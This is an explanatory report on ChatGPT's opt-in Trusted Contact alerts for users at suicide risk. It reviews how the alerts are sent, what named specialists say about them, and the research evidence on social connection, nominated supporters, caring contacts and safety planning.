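# Suicide-prevention experts' assessments of ChatGPT's Trusted Contact alerts

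## What Trusted Contact does and how an alert is sent

Trusted Contact is an optional safety feature of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and is off by default. An adult user who turns it on names one other adult, and OpenAI may send that person a short message if the user's conversations point to a serious risk of suicide. OpenAI began releasing the feature on 7 May 2026 and announced it in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

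OpenAI bases its case for the feature on social connection, which it counts among the most important protective factors against suicide, meaning factors associated with lower risk, whether or not they cause it. But a person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may have told nobody else. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, an August 2026 report by the US public radio network NPR, is about a 29-year-old woman who had confided in the chatbot while neither her parents nor her therapist knew how serious her condition was. She died by suicide more than a year before Trusted Contact existed.

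NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported in September that suicide-prevention specialists see some possible benefit in the alerts but also have reservations. Much of what they say, for and against, depends on exactly how the procedure works.

### Setting it up

The user opens ChatGPT's settings, selects "Trusted contact", and enters the contact's name and email address. A phone number is optional, though OpenAI recommends giving one. The user then ticks a consent box and saves, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*.

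ChatGPT next sends the contact an invitation by email, text message, WhatsApp or in-app message. The invitation explains the role and includes the user's name and email address so that the contact can get in touch. The contact has one week to accept, and the feature does nothing until they do, according to *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's main help page on it. If the contact declines or does not respond within the week, OpenAI informs the user, who can ask someone else. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* tells people who receive an invitation that they do not need a ChatGPT account.

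Each account can have only one contact. To change a contact's details, the user has to remove the person and add them again, and the contact then has to accept a new invitation within a week. Someone who updates a friend's phone number therefore has no active contact until the friend accepts. The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact then receives a brief notice. The contact can also withdraw.

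The user and the trusted contact must both be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. The feature is available in most countries and territories, but only on personal accounts, not in ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu workspaces. As of mid-September 2026, it did not cover spoken conversations with ChatGPT, but OpenAI told NPR at the time that it was working on this.

OpenAI advises users to choose a family member or close friend they can usually reach, and to talk to that person before sending the invitation. Its setup instructions suggest wording for this conversation. For example, a user might explain that a message from ChatGPT would mean they could use a check-in, and that they would prefer a phone call. This preparation is optional, and a contact can accept the invitation without it.

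### From a flag to an alert

Once the contact has accepted, automated systems monitor the user's conversations and flag talk of suicide that suggests what OpenAI calls "a serious safety concern". OpenAI's announcement and help page do not define this phrase or list the signs that the software looks for.

When a conversation is flagged, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify their contact. It encourages the user to reach out to that person directly and suggests conversation starters. No human reviewer has read anything at this point. According to the help page, the conversation will not go to human review and OpenAI will not notify the contact unless the user has seen this notice. A user may see the notice without an alert being sent afterward.

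Next, a small team of "specially trained people" reviews the situation. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the team's size or its members' qualifications. The company aims to complete each review in under an hour. That target excludes the time the contact needs to notice the message, which may arrive at night or during working hours, and then reach the user.

If human reviewers conclude that a conversation flagged by the software may indicate a serious safety concern, OpenAI sends the alert by email, text message, WhatsApp or in-app notification. The reviewers can stop an alert after a mistaken flag, but they never see conversations the software did not flag. OpenAI does not describe a second notice telling the user that the alert has been sent.

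OpenAI has published a sample of the message. It names the user and says that the company recently detected a conversation in which they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern. It says the contact is receiving the message so that they can reach out. A short section on how to help says that small actions, such as getting in touch and expressing care, can make a difference, and links to advice on starting the conversation. It also assures contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe and need not act as a counsellor or crisis responder. The message ends by cautioning that the system may have misread the conversation or may not reflect how the user feels now, and advises calling emergency services or a crisis helpline if immediate safety is in doubt.

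The contact gets no transcript, quotation or summary of the chat, a limit that OpenAI presents as a protection of the user's privacy. The sample alert also does not rate urgency, and it indicates time only with the word "recently". A contact therefore has to ask the user how serious the situation is. OpenAI advises contacts to ask plainly and calmly whether the person is thinking about suicide, to listen, and to avoid guilt or judgment. If the user does not answer, OpenAI advises trying another way of reaching them, or considering approaching someone else the user trusts. If there may be immediate danger, it tells contacts to call the emergency services.

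OpenAI says Trusted Contact is not an emergency service or crisis response system and does not replace mental health care. OpenAI also warns users on its help page not to rely on the feature alone, because the contact may be unable to respond right away. ChatGPT still directs people to local helplines, such as the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline in the United States, and OpenAI trains it to refuse requests for instructions on suicide or self-harm.

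### "Self-harm" and "suicide"

OpenAI has described the trigger in two ways. In its May announcement, OpenAI said that the software looks for users who may be talking about "self-harm", and that the contact receives an alert that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way. The August 2026 copy of the help page, the most recent one found, uses "suicide" in both descriptions. The sample alert and the guidance on what an alert means also use "suicide".

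Self-harm is a broader term than suicide because it includes injuries that people inflict on themselves with no wish to die. Read literally, the May wording therefore covers conversations that the help page's wording leaves out. OpenAI already used "suicide" in a June copy of the same page, with an identical sample alert, and in August company spokesperson Gaby Raila was still telling NPR that the alert mentions self-harm. The wording therefore does not show that the policy changed in August. OpenAI gives no reason for the difference. Whether it affects which conversations lead to an alert depends on how the software and the reviewers apply the undefined test of a serious safety concern.

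### How many people are involved

Journalists usually quote OpenAI's estimate that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The company published it in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025, along with an estimate that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent.

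NPR calculated that the first percentage equals about 1.35 million people a week, based on ChatGPT's own count of 900 million users worldwide. It noted that this figure is right only if the count is accurate.

The estimate is rough for other reasons too. OpenAI called its analysis initial and warned that, because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly. With 900 million users, a shift of one hundredth of a percentage point adds or removes 90,000 people. NPR also applied a share that OpenAI published in October 2025 to a user count NPR quoted in August 2026, which assumes the share had stayed the same. In September, NPR described the group more loosely, as more than a million weekly users who "discuss suicide and self-harm". That description is broader than OpenAI's category, since a bereaved relative or a nursing student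 may discuss suicide at length with no plan or intent.

The 1.35 million includes users who have never named a contact, so it is larger than the number of people an alert could help. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but gave no numbers. Enrolment also affects the review team's workload. If all 1.35 million had a contact and the software flagged each of them once a week, reviewers would have about 8,000 cases an hour. The real workload is presumably far smaller, but nobody outside the company can say by how much without enrolment figures.

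### Origins and later changes

OpenAI first raised the idea publicly on 26 August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), writing that "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises weighed heavily on it. At the time, its reviewers could refer a user to the police over an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, but OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm, citing the private nature of the conversations. If an adult was at risk of suicide, ChatGPT offered support and pointed them to professional help and helplines. OpenAI said it was considering letting users opt in to having ChatGPT contact a designated person "in severe cases". It was also exploring one-click messages to friends and relatives with suggested wording, and a trusted emergency contact for teenagers, under parental oversight.

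That same week, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported on 2 September. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published at the same time as the Axios report, previewed the company's plans for the next 120 days. According to Axios, these included letting people add trusted contacts, and OpenAI promised to launch as many of the improvements as possible before the end of the year. The 120 days ended on 31 December, and Trusted Contact launched a little over four months later.

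OpenAI introduced alerts for parents of teenage users well before Trusted Contact, as part of the parental controls it released on 29 September 2025 and described in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) linked the release to the same family's wrongful-death suit. The procedure is similar to Trusted Contact's. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) explained that if ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be in distress, a human reviewer decides whether to alert a parent by email, text message or app notification, and that OpenAI does not share the teenager's conversations.

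OpenAI says that Trusted Contact builds on these parental alerts. Its trigger is narrower than that of the parental alerts, which respond to signs of acute distress in general. Adults also choose their own contact and can remove that person without giving a reason, whereas a teenager's alert goes to the parent or guardian whose account is linked to the teenager's.

Families have continued to sue AI companies, and NPR reported that by August 2026 many of these companies faced lawsuits alleging that their chatbots had led people to suicide or supported them in it. OpenAI did not mention the litigation when it launched Trusted Contact. It said that clinicians, researchers and outside organizations, including the American Psychological Association, had guided the design.

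There is little sign that the feature has changed since. Between the June and August copies of the help page, OpenAI changed only the instructions for checking a contact's status and for sending feedback. Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 14 August to 30 October 2026 nor the 12 to 16 November entries in its *Note de lansare*, the Romanian edition of its general release notes, mention Trusted Contact.

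## Who has assessed the alerts, and their overall verdicts

Seven named specialists have commented publicly on Trusted Contact. Two, both with ties to OpenAI, praised the feature in the company's launch announcement. Three American suicide-prevention specialists gave mixed views in NPR's reports of August and September 2026, and two Indian clinicians voiced doubts to the broadcaster NDTV the day after the launch. None of the seven cites data on whether an alert has helped anyone. NPR's health correspondent Rhitu Chatterjee replied "We don't know yet" when asked on air whether the feature was helping people at risk (*She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, 2026).

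OpenAI quotes two of the seven, who endorsed a product that they or their organizations had advised on. Most of the others judged it as outsiders, using general knowledge of suicide prevention or psychiatry. One of these outsiders, the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, also tried the feature.

### The advisers OpenAI quotes

Arthur Evans is chief executive of the American Psychological Association (APA), the largest professional body for psychologists in the United States. In OpenAI's launch announcement, he called social connection "a powerful protective factor" and said that people who have freely chosen someone they trust in advance may find it easier to turn to others when they most need support. In the published quotation, he praises this preparation but does not mention the software that flags conversations, the human reviewers or the message to the contact.

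Evans was not an outside assessor, since the APA had helped guide the alerts' design. OpenAI and the APA have since taken on more work together. *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, sets out plans for guidance for parents, resources for clinicians and school psychologists, and meetings with teenagers and families. Evans endorses that work too. Neither announcement states whether payment is involved.

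The other endorsement came from Munmun De Choudhury, a professor of interactive computing at Georgia Tech who uses computational methods to study how online technologies affect mental health. She said the feature encouraged her and called it "a step forward to human empowerment". De Choudhury sits on OpenAI's advisory council on well-being. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced the members that October, almost seven months before Trusted Contact launched. They meet with OpenAI regularly and advise it on questions such as which guardrails would best support users. OpenAI had already consulted some of them about its alerts to parents, and it credits them with shaping the tone of those messages. It has not published what De Choudhury or any other member recommended for Trusted Contact, and it says it remains responsible for its own decisions. The page introducing the council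 does not mention pay.

The council's membership drew criticism from the start. A news article headlined *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* identified a gap that is especially relevant to this feature. OpenAI's short biographies of the members cover child development, digital wellness, behavioural technology and public health. None lists suicide prevention as a specialty, although biographies of a sentence or two may omit relevant work. OpenAI also cites advice from a network of more than 260 licensed physicians in 60 countries, but its launch announcement names none of them and does not report what they thought of the design.

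The advisers may have seen things that outsiders cannot, such as internal tests or the reviewers' training. Their support is reasonable evidence that a leading psychologist and a researcher on technology and mental health consider the general approach sound. It is weaker evidence on the details, because OpenAI chose the quotations for a product launch and was unlikely to print a hostile one. Readers cannot tell what reservations the advisers raised in private, or whether the company acted on them. Scientists who study developmental psychology and AI made a similar complaint in December 2025, before the feature existed, in a commentary on OpenAI's research grants (UC Riverside, 2025). They accepted that the company's advisers were "genuinely credible" but objected that the advisers gave their advice in private.

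### The specialists NPR interviewed

Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, called Trusted Contact "a small step in the right direction" in NPR's coverage. In August NPR reported her reasons for calling it small. The feature is optional, and a user can avoid it by opening another account with no contact attached. If a contact does not accept the invitation, that could add to the strain on someone already struggling. She also said the feature puts the responsibility back on the user, and she would rather see AI companies work directly with crisis services such as 988. In September she added by email that ideally all users would be offered the feature before they are in an emergency.

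NPR mentions no tie between Wilcox and OpenAI and does not say whether she tried the feature. She comments as an independent expert, drawing on what she knows about suicide and how the feature is meant to work. Experts are good at foreseeing problems this way, but they cannot tell how common those problems are. OpenAI's records and interviews with users would be needed to learn whether many contacts decline and how users react when they do.

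Whiteside is chief executive of Now Matters Now, a non-profit that runs peer support groups for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived suicide attempts. She told NPR in September that the feature could help some people, especially those who, like the members of her groups, already understand how much human connection can help in a crisis. She had tried the feature and found the steps quite simple, though she thought they might be harder to follow for someone who is very upset. NPR does not describe her setting off a flag or an alert, so her experience is not evidence of how well the software and the reviewers recognize danger.

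Whiteside was calling for stronger chatbot safeguards before Trusted Contact launched. *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Allen Frances, 2025), an interview with her from six months before the launch, describes her as a researcher and clinician who has had suicidal thoughts herself. She is the only one of the seven whose published profile mentions such experience. In the interview, she said that her coalition of clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience had written to OpenAI and other chatbot companies to ask for stronger safeguards. The coalition commended OpenAI's parental controls but said that such measures were "not nearly enough". It asked, among other things, that chatbots consistently direct people who mention suicidal thoughts to trusted humans and crisis lines.

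Trusted Contact partly meets that request, so Whiteside's qualified approval is consistent with a position she held before the feature existed. Neither NPR nor Frances reports that Whiteside has worked for OpenAI. But years earlier, her team helped Facebook and Instagram create resources for users who posted about suicide, and she cited that project as proof that technology companies and mental health professionals can cooperate.

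Jennifer Lockman, also a psychologist, runs a suicide prevention clinic. NPR places it at "the University of Alabama", but its link to her profile leads to UAB Medicine, the health system of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, so the clinic is probably there rather than at the separate University of Alabama in Tuscaloosa. Lockman called the feature "another opportunity to provide human support and connection", but she was unsure whether a chatbot can help people overcome their reluctance to reach out. She also said it cannot replicate how a trained provider helps a patient decide whom to name. NPR does not report that she has any tie to OpenAI or has tested the feature either.

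All three Americans' assessments come from the same short series of NPR reports. NPR chose whom to interview and what to quote, and three people are too few to represent a profession, so their agreement on some points could easily reflect who happened to be interviewed.

### Two clinicians in India

The NDTV article appeared on 8 May 2026, when experts had little to judge beyond OpenAI's own description. Samir Parikh, director of mental health at the hospital group Fortis Healthcare, contrasted the feature with a therapist, who he said considers various factors before deciding when and how to involve another person, and ideally always does so with consent. Nimesh Desai, a senior psychiatrist and former director of the Institute of Human Behaviour and Allied Sciences in Delhi, questioned whether anyone can develop algorithms that capture "the finer nuances of various thought anomalies".

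These doubts concern how software compares with clinical judgment, and NDTV quotes neither man on whether the feature is worth having. The article itself is harsher. NDTV asks, without attributing either question to the clinicians, whether users will stop confiding in ChatGPT if it becomes a "mandatory reporter" and whether reviewers will understand Indian culture. The "mandatory reporter" comparison is loose, because the law requires mandatory reporters to notify the authorities, while an alert goes to a person the user has chosen. NDTV gives no sign that Parikh or Desai had advised OpenAI or tried the feature.

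### Comments on chatbots in general

Far more specialists have spoken about chatbots and suicide than about Trusted Contact. Vaile Wright, the APA's senior director of healthcare innovations, appears in the August NPR report that includes Wilcox's comments on the feature. She said that safety guardrails can start to fail, that the business model of general-purpose chatbots is to keep users engaged as long as possible, and that regulation should uncover errors before a product reaches the public. Although the APA had advised on Trusted Contact, NPR quotes nothing from her about the feature, so her remarks do not count for or against it.

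The same caution applies to some of what the other specialists said. Wilcox's statement that AI tools "do not connect at-risk people to the right type of interventions" was about chatbots generally. Chatterjee said on air that the experts she had interviewed thought such chatbots had become much safer over the past year, but this was also a general view and not a verdict on the alerts.

Charities have mostly written about the wider subject too, several of them before the feature existed. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a February briefing from the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans, calls for all chatbots to come under the UK's Online Safety Act. It draws on a panel of people with lived experience, who valued chatbots' privacy and constant availability but worried that chatbots might not recognize a crisis or its urgency. Samaritans also advises technology platforms on chatbot safety, though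 the briefing does not name them. In *How A.I. Can Impact Mental Health* (2025), Christine Yu Moutier, chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, introduced a series of short videos that included a warning about intense engagement with AI.

*Is ChatGPT Helpful When You're Having Suicidal Thoughts?*, from Quebec's Suicide.ca, advises readers that ChatGPT cannot replace a counsellor or a specialized support service. Of these statements, The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* comes closest to Trusted Contact. It asks companies to build one-tap links to parents, counsellors and crisis services, followed by caring messages one to three days later. However, the letter is about young people, and Trusted Contact is only for adults.

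There are few public assessments of the alerts themselves. No crisis line appears to have published one, and among suicide-prevention charities only Now Matters Now has commented, through Whiteside. She is also almost the only source for the views of people who have lived through a suicidal crisis. She draws on her own experience and on focus groups whose participants, she says, wanted an option of this kind. There may be more reactions in languages other than English.

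### Where the specialists agree and differ

None of the seven has called on OpenAI to withdraw the feature, and none says it has prevented a suicide. Evans, Whiteside and Lockman treat connection with other people as protective. Evans, Wilcox and Whiteside see value in choosing a contact before a crisis begins.

The experts differ on how much the feature adds. Evans and De Choudhury express no reservations in the statements OpenAI published. Wilcox considers it a small improvement on what ChatGPT did before, and Whiteside expects it to suit some people better than others. Lockman sees it as an extra opportunity for support, but one that the people most in need may be reluctant to take.

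Their doubts also concern different stages of the process. The three Americans who spoke to NPR worry mainly about whether users will set the feature up and be willing to involve someone else. Parikh and Desai worry more about whether software can judge a person's state of mind and when to bring in another person. Only Wilcox argues for bringing a trained crisis counsellor into the conversation.

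The assessments differ most sharply over the feature being voluntary. Evans praises the design for preserving users' choice, and Parikh says that a therapist should ideally have consent before involving anyone. Wilcox sees users' ability to decline or get around the feature as one of its weaknesses.

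## Whether human connection protects, and whether an alert provides it

Lockman told NPR that connection and belonging protect people who have suicidal thoughts, and Evans and Whiteside say much the same. Six months before the launch, Whiteside told Frances that chatbots should be bridges to other people, not therapists, and that "messy, complicated, human connection" is how people get through suicidal thoughts. Her coalition argued in a letter to chatbot companies that most suicidal crises are brief, and that systems that put human connection first in those moments can prevent deaths.

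The idea that human connection protects against suicide supports the alerts only if three things are true. Connection must itself lower the risk, rather than just be more common among people already at low risk. An alert must lead to real contact between the user and the person alerted. And that person's response must help.

Researchers have studied the link between connection and suicide extensively, but nobody has published data on what contacts do after an alert or how well users choose them. The best indirect evidence comes from trials of older programmes, in which people at risk named supporters or received messages of concern.

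### Belonging and burdensomeness

Researchers often explain the value of connection with the interpersonal theory of suicide. The psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed it in 2005, and Van Orden and colleagues stated its hypotheses more precisely in *The interpersonal theory of suicide* (2010). According to the theory, suicidal desire is most dangerous when thwarted belongingness and perceived burdensomeness occur together and the person has lost hope that either will change. Thwarted belongingness is an unmet need to belong. *First- and Second-Generation Psychological Theories of Suicidal Behaviour* gives loneliness and the loss of a spouse as examples. Perceived burdensomeness is a person's belief that others would be better off without them.

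In this account, a person must have both the desire for suicide and the capability to attempt it. Van Orden and colleagues trace that capability to repeated painful or frightening experiences that gradually dull fear. Li, Ju and Guo (2026), in *Perceived burdensomeness and suicidal ideation*, cite an estimate that about 20% of people who have suicidal thoughts eventually attempt suicide, which fits this distinction between desire and capability.

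If the theory is right, an alert could help by showing the user that somebody cares enough to call. It could also make things worse, because a person who already feels like a burden would learn that a company has sent a worrying message about them to a friend. No one has tested which effect is stronger. Feeling like a burden may also keep some people from naming a contact.

The theory has fairly good support, though the data support its variables more than the particular way it combines them. A 2017 meta-analysis by Chu, Buchman-Schmitt and colleagues, also titled *The interpersonal theory of suicide*, pooled 122 published and unpublished samples. Low belonging combined with high burdensomeness was associated with suicidal thoughts, and those two combined with capability for suicide were associated with more past attempts. These effects were modest, and other combinations of the same variables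 predicted risk about as well.

The evidence is stronger for burdensomeness than for belonging. *A systematic review of the predictions of the Interpersonal-Psychological Theory*, by Ma, Batterham and colleagues, found that burdensomeness had the most robust effect on suicidal thoughts. They cautioned that many of the studies surveyed people only once and relied on students. Li and colleagues' study also has these weaknesses, as it surveyed 2,167 first-year students once, at a university in Guangdong, China. It found a correlation of 0.40 between perceived burdensomeness and how often students had seriously thought about suicide in the past six months, which means the two measures share about 16% of their variation.

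Results for belonging are less consistent. *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?*, a systematic review, covers several studies in which burdensomeness was associated with more severe suicidal thoughts but thwarted belongingness was not. *Beyond diagnostic categories*, a review of research on university students, describes a study that followed students over time, in which thwarted belongingness had no significant direct effect on later thoughts of death or self-harm. It contributed only through hopelessness and in combination with burdensomeness.

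*Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Harm Thoughts and Behaviors* reviews studies in which researchers questioned people repeatedly in daily life, which helps show whether a feeling comes before suicidal thoughts or only alongside them. Perceived burdensomeness predicted later suicidal thoughts in several of the studies. Some researchers found that a low sense of belonging also came first, but others found no such pattern. This disagreement complicates the case for alerts, which depends on changing how connected someone feels at a particular moment.

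However, the two states may be hard to separate in practice. The review of adolescent research also describes young inpatients who had a treatment aimed specifically at burdensomeness. Afterwards, their sense of belonging also improved and their suicidal thoughts lessened.

*Mapping interpersonal-to-cognitive pathways with suicidal ideation* offers one reason why the results on belonging are weak. People who are married or serve in the military have many social ties but can still be at risk. Ties may need to make people feel accepted, recognized and valued in order to protect them, and critical or hostile relationships do not. If so, a call from someone who doesn't make a user feel this way could leave them no better off, even if it is well timed.

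### How strongly support and suicide risk are linked

Darvishi, Poorolajal and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Social Support in Preventing Suicidal Ideations and Behaviors*, pooled 118 observational studies with 692,266 participants to compare people with high and low social support from any source, including family, friends, neighbours, colleagues and support groups. The table gives their main results as ratios, and a ratio below 1 means people with high support fared better. For example, if 100 in 1,000 people with low support had suicidal thoughts, an odds ratio of 0.78 would imply about 80 in 1,000 with high support.

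| Outcome | One-time surveys and case-control studies, all | The same, after exclusions | Studies that followed people over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.72 (77 studies) | 0.78 (42 studies) | 0.82 (5 studies, after exclusions) |
| Suicide attempts | 0.78 (39 studies) | 0.96 (20 studies) | 0.80, not significant (2 studies) |
| Deaths by suicide | 0.51 (7 studies) | 0.88 (2 studies) | 0.53 (2 studies) |

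The original results disagreed so much that the reviewers removed studies one at a time, always taking out the one that added most to the disagreement, until the rest were reasonably consistent. For suicide attempts, these exclusions reduced the apparent benefit from 22% lower odds to 4%. The smaller figure reflects only the studies that agree with one another, so the real link may be stronger. The reviewers also found statistical signs of publication bias for attempts and deaths, but correcting for it did not change the results.

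One of their subgroup results is more relevant to the alerts because it covers people with mental disorders, who probably resemble the users an alert is meant for more than the general population does. In that subgroup, high support was associated with fewer suicidal thoughts (a ratio of 0.77 in nine studies) but showed no visible association with attempts (0.99 in three studies). Three studies are too few to settle whether support affects attempts.

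None of this establishes that support causes the lower risk. Suicidal people may withdraw from their friends or take a bleaker view of the support they have. Depression can also both strain friendships and raise the risk of suicide. Following people over time helps with the first problem, because researchers measure support before the outcome, but they still need to adjust for depression. Darvishi and colleagues list age, income, marital status and smoking among the factors they adjusted for, but not depression. They call for intervention trials.

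*Risk and protective factors for suicidal ideation and suicide attempts*, a meta-analysis of longitudinal studies of Chinese university students, reports a similar result, with social support the only protective factor to reach statistical significance. The result has a similar limit, because the reviewers had few other protective factors to compare, among them resilience and family economic status.

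In its launch announcement, OpenAI calls connection a protective factor "to reduce suicide risk". That wording implies that connection lowers the risk, which the observational studies cannot show.

The studies also used questionnaires on social support, which measure how much help a person feels they can draw on from everyone around them. That support is more lasting than a check-in, and someone who scores high may have had dependable friends for years. Only a trial can show what happens when an outsider prompts one friend to step in.

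### Adults named by teenagers in hospital

The closest trials to Trusted Contact are two that tested the Youth-Nominated Support Team (YST), a programme for suicidal teenagers in psychiatric hospitals. Cheryl King, a professor of psychiatry at the University of Michigan, led both trials. As with Trusted Contact, the person at risk chooses who will support them.

King and colleagues reported the first trial in 2006 in *Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)*. They randomly assigned 289 adolescents to usual treatment with or without the programme. After six months, the programme had made no overall difference to suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or related problems in functioning. Girls in the programme reported a greater drop in suicidal thoughts than other girls, but that analysis grouped participants by the treatment they received rather than the one they were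 assigned, which weakened random assignment's protection against bias.

For the second version, the researchers accepted only adults as supporters and shortened the programme from six months to three. CrimeSolutions' *Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II (YST-II)*, a profile in a US Department of Justice database of programme evaluations, describes the procedure. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 named an average of about 3.4 adults each from their family, school or community, with their parents' approval, as NEJM Journal Watch notes. Staff worked out with the family how to approach these adults and then invited them.

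The adults attended a session of about an hour on the teenager's diagnosis and treatment plan, warning signs of suicide, emergency services and ways of talking with adolescents. Staff then phoned the adults weekly for three months and urged them to contact the teenager every week. The staff were psychologists, social workers and psychiatric nurses with at least three years' experience. They took 12 hours of training in the programme and had to pass an exam.

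King and colleagues assigned 223 teenagers to this programme and 225 to usual treatment alone. Suicidal thoughts fell faster in the programme group over the first six weeks, mainly among teenagers who had attempted suicide more than once. By 12 months, the two groups did not differ in suicidal thoughts, depression, hopelessness or everyday functioning, and the programme had not reduced attempts. NEJM Journal Watch says the programme reduced suicidal thoughts and improved functioning, which is more favourable than these results support.

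King and colleagues later found fewer deaths in the programme group when they checked national death records 11 to 14 years after the teenagers had entered the trial. Thirteen people from the usual-treatment group had died (5.8%), compared with two from the programme group (0.9%). Drug-related deaths made up most of the difference. Three people in the usual-treatment group and one in the programme group had died by suicide, but this difference was not statistically significant, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019).

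Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy, judged the trial well conducted but warned that the mortality result could be a false positive, because the researchers had measured many outcomes and had not named overall mortality in advance as a main one. The finding is also unusual. *Mortality in adolescents after therapeutic intervention for self-harm*, a meta-analysis of 24 trials with 3,470 adolescents, reports no significant effect of treatment on mortality. CrimeSolutions gave the result more weight, raising its 2014 rating of the programme from "No Effects" to "Promising" after reviewing the new study in 2020.

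If the result was not chance, the programme may have saved lives by keeping teenagers in treatment rather than by making them feel less alone. The adults' role included encouraging them to stay in treatment. Over the first year, teenagers in the programme attended more outpatient therapy sessions than the others (26.2 against 22.5), and more of them took part in outpatient treatment for drugs or alcohol (12.1% against 6.0%). A ChatGPT contact receives only general encouragement to help the user find further support, and may not know whether the user has a therapist.

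The contact is also far less prepared than the YST adults in every other way, receiving only a written invitation, one message and links to advice. Trained adults with weekly professional backing produced no lasting drop in suicidal thoughts, so an untrained friend with a single message is unlikely to do better. Alerts may have an advantage in timing, because they are meant to prompt a call soon after someone has talked about suicide, whereas the YST adults kept to a weekly routine. One call from a friend could also change more for a ChatGPT user, who may have told nobody, than for teenagers leaving hospital, whose clinicians and parents already know about the danger.

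### Caring contacts

Whiteside's coalition urged AI developers to learn from caring contacts, among other methods. Caring contacts are brief messages of unconditional care and concern that patients receive periodically over one to two years, according to *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention*. *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care* mentions that Whiteside's organization, Now Matters Now, offers clinics free wording for these messages.

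The psychiatrist Jerome Motto and his colleague Bostrom ran the original trial with more than 800 patients who had been hospitalized for depression or suicide risk and had refused further treatment. One group received short letters of concern over five years, and the other received none. In the first two years, the group that received letters had a significantly lower suicide rate, according to *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care*.

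Later researchers have had trouble repeating this result. The same editorial describes a meta-analysis of five further studies, which showed no overall effect on deaths by suicide. After two years, risk was lower with caring contacts in two of the studies and higher in one. The editorial suggests that if the messages work, they probably work best for patients like Motto and Bostrom's, who had turned down other care. *One Size Does Not Fit All*, a clinical review, is more positive. It cites a larger review that found caring contacts generally effective against suicidal behaviour. It also cites a trial in which suicidal military personnel who received text messages did better on some measures over 12 months, including the number of suicide attempts.

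This research therefore gives some support to the idea that a small gesture can matter to someone in despair, which is its strongest point in favor of Trusted Contact. But a caring contact goes straight to the patient from a service that has treated them, whether or not they are in crisis, and requires nothing of them. An alert goes to a third person, who has to decide what to do, and the user then has to respond to a frightened friend's questions about suicide. OpenAI advises contacts to end the conversation with a plan to check in again. If a trusted contact followed that advice for several months, their support would be closer to what the trials tested.

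### Safety plans and other brief help

In clinical practice, people often name their supporters in a safety plan. The psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed the best-known version, in which a clinician and patient work out together the patient's warning signs, ways of coping and sources of support. Major guidelines in Britain and the United States recommend this kind of planning, as Homan, Marciniak and colleagues note in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (2026).

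Their review covers 36 randomized trials of brief help for adults who had attempted suicide, from short courses of therapy to phone calls and postcards. Participants averaged about 36 years old, so they are closer to Trusted Contact's users, at least in age, than the YST teenagers were. Across 23 trials, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with brief help than in the comparison groups (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Suicidal thoughts also fell slightly.

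Homan and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on suicide attempts as moderate. When they used a method that adjusts for missing studies, the reduction shrank to 16% and was no longer statistically significant, though they considered the method unreliable when results vary as much as these did. They found no good evidence that brief help brought more people into mental health care, one of the things OpenAI hopes contacts will do.

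These averages reveal little about safety plans alone. The one trial listed as pairing a safety plan with follow-up calls tested only whether the approach was feasible. The review is more useful for judging single contacts, because patients in four of the comparisons it lists received just one remote contact. It lists a phone call one month after discharge as effective, but not a call after three months, a crisis postcard, or a card that encouraged people to seek help. The four comparisons differ too much to support firm conclusions, but they give little reason to expect much from one message, and the results for the two calls suggest that timing may matter.

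Clinicians or trained workers usually provide this kind of help directly to the patient. An alert depends on a friend or relative doing something useful without that training.

### Choosing the right person

Lockman objects that a chatbot cannot match a trained provider's help in choosing a contact, which happens before any alert is sent. A clinician can ask how a friend reacted the last time the patient was in trouble, or whether the two have fallen out since. The patient may then choose someone other than the person who first came to mind.

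On its setup page, OpenAI advises users to pick someone they know well and have an ongoing relationship with, feel comfortable being honest with, and trust to respond with care. It suggests finding a private moment to talk and explaining what kind of support would help, such as just listening. OpenAI also says users can tell the person if they aren't ready to share everything at once. It says the guidance is based on "third-party expert advice" but does not name the experts.

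If hostile relationships fail to protect people, it makes sense to advise users to choose someone they trust to respond with care. But a help page has no way to detect a poor choice. Someone who has lived for years with a critical parent may sincerely believe that the parent is the natural person to name.

There is a little evidence that people benefit from working through such decisions with someone else. One trial in the review by Homan and colleagues tested a peer-led programme on strategic disclosure, which means deciding whether, how and to whom to talk about a suicide attempt. They list it as effective compared with a waiting list. But professionals helped the teenagers in both YST trials recruit their supporters, and lasting benefits were still hard to find. Lockman's objection is a clinical judgment, and no trial seems to have tested it directly by comparing supporters whom patients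 chose with a clinician's help against supporters they chose alone.

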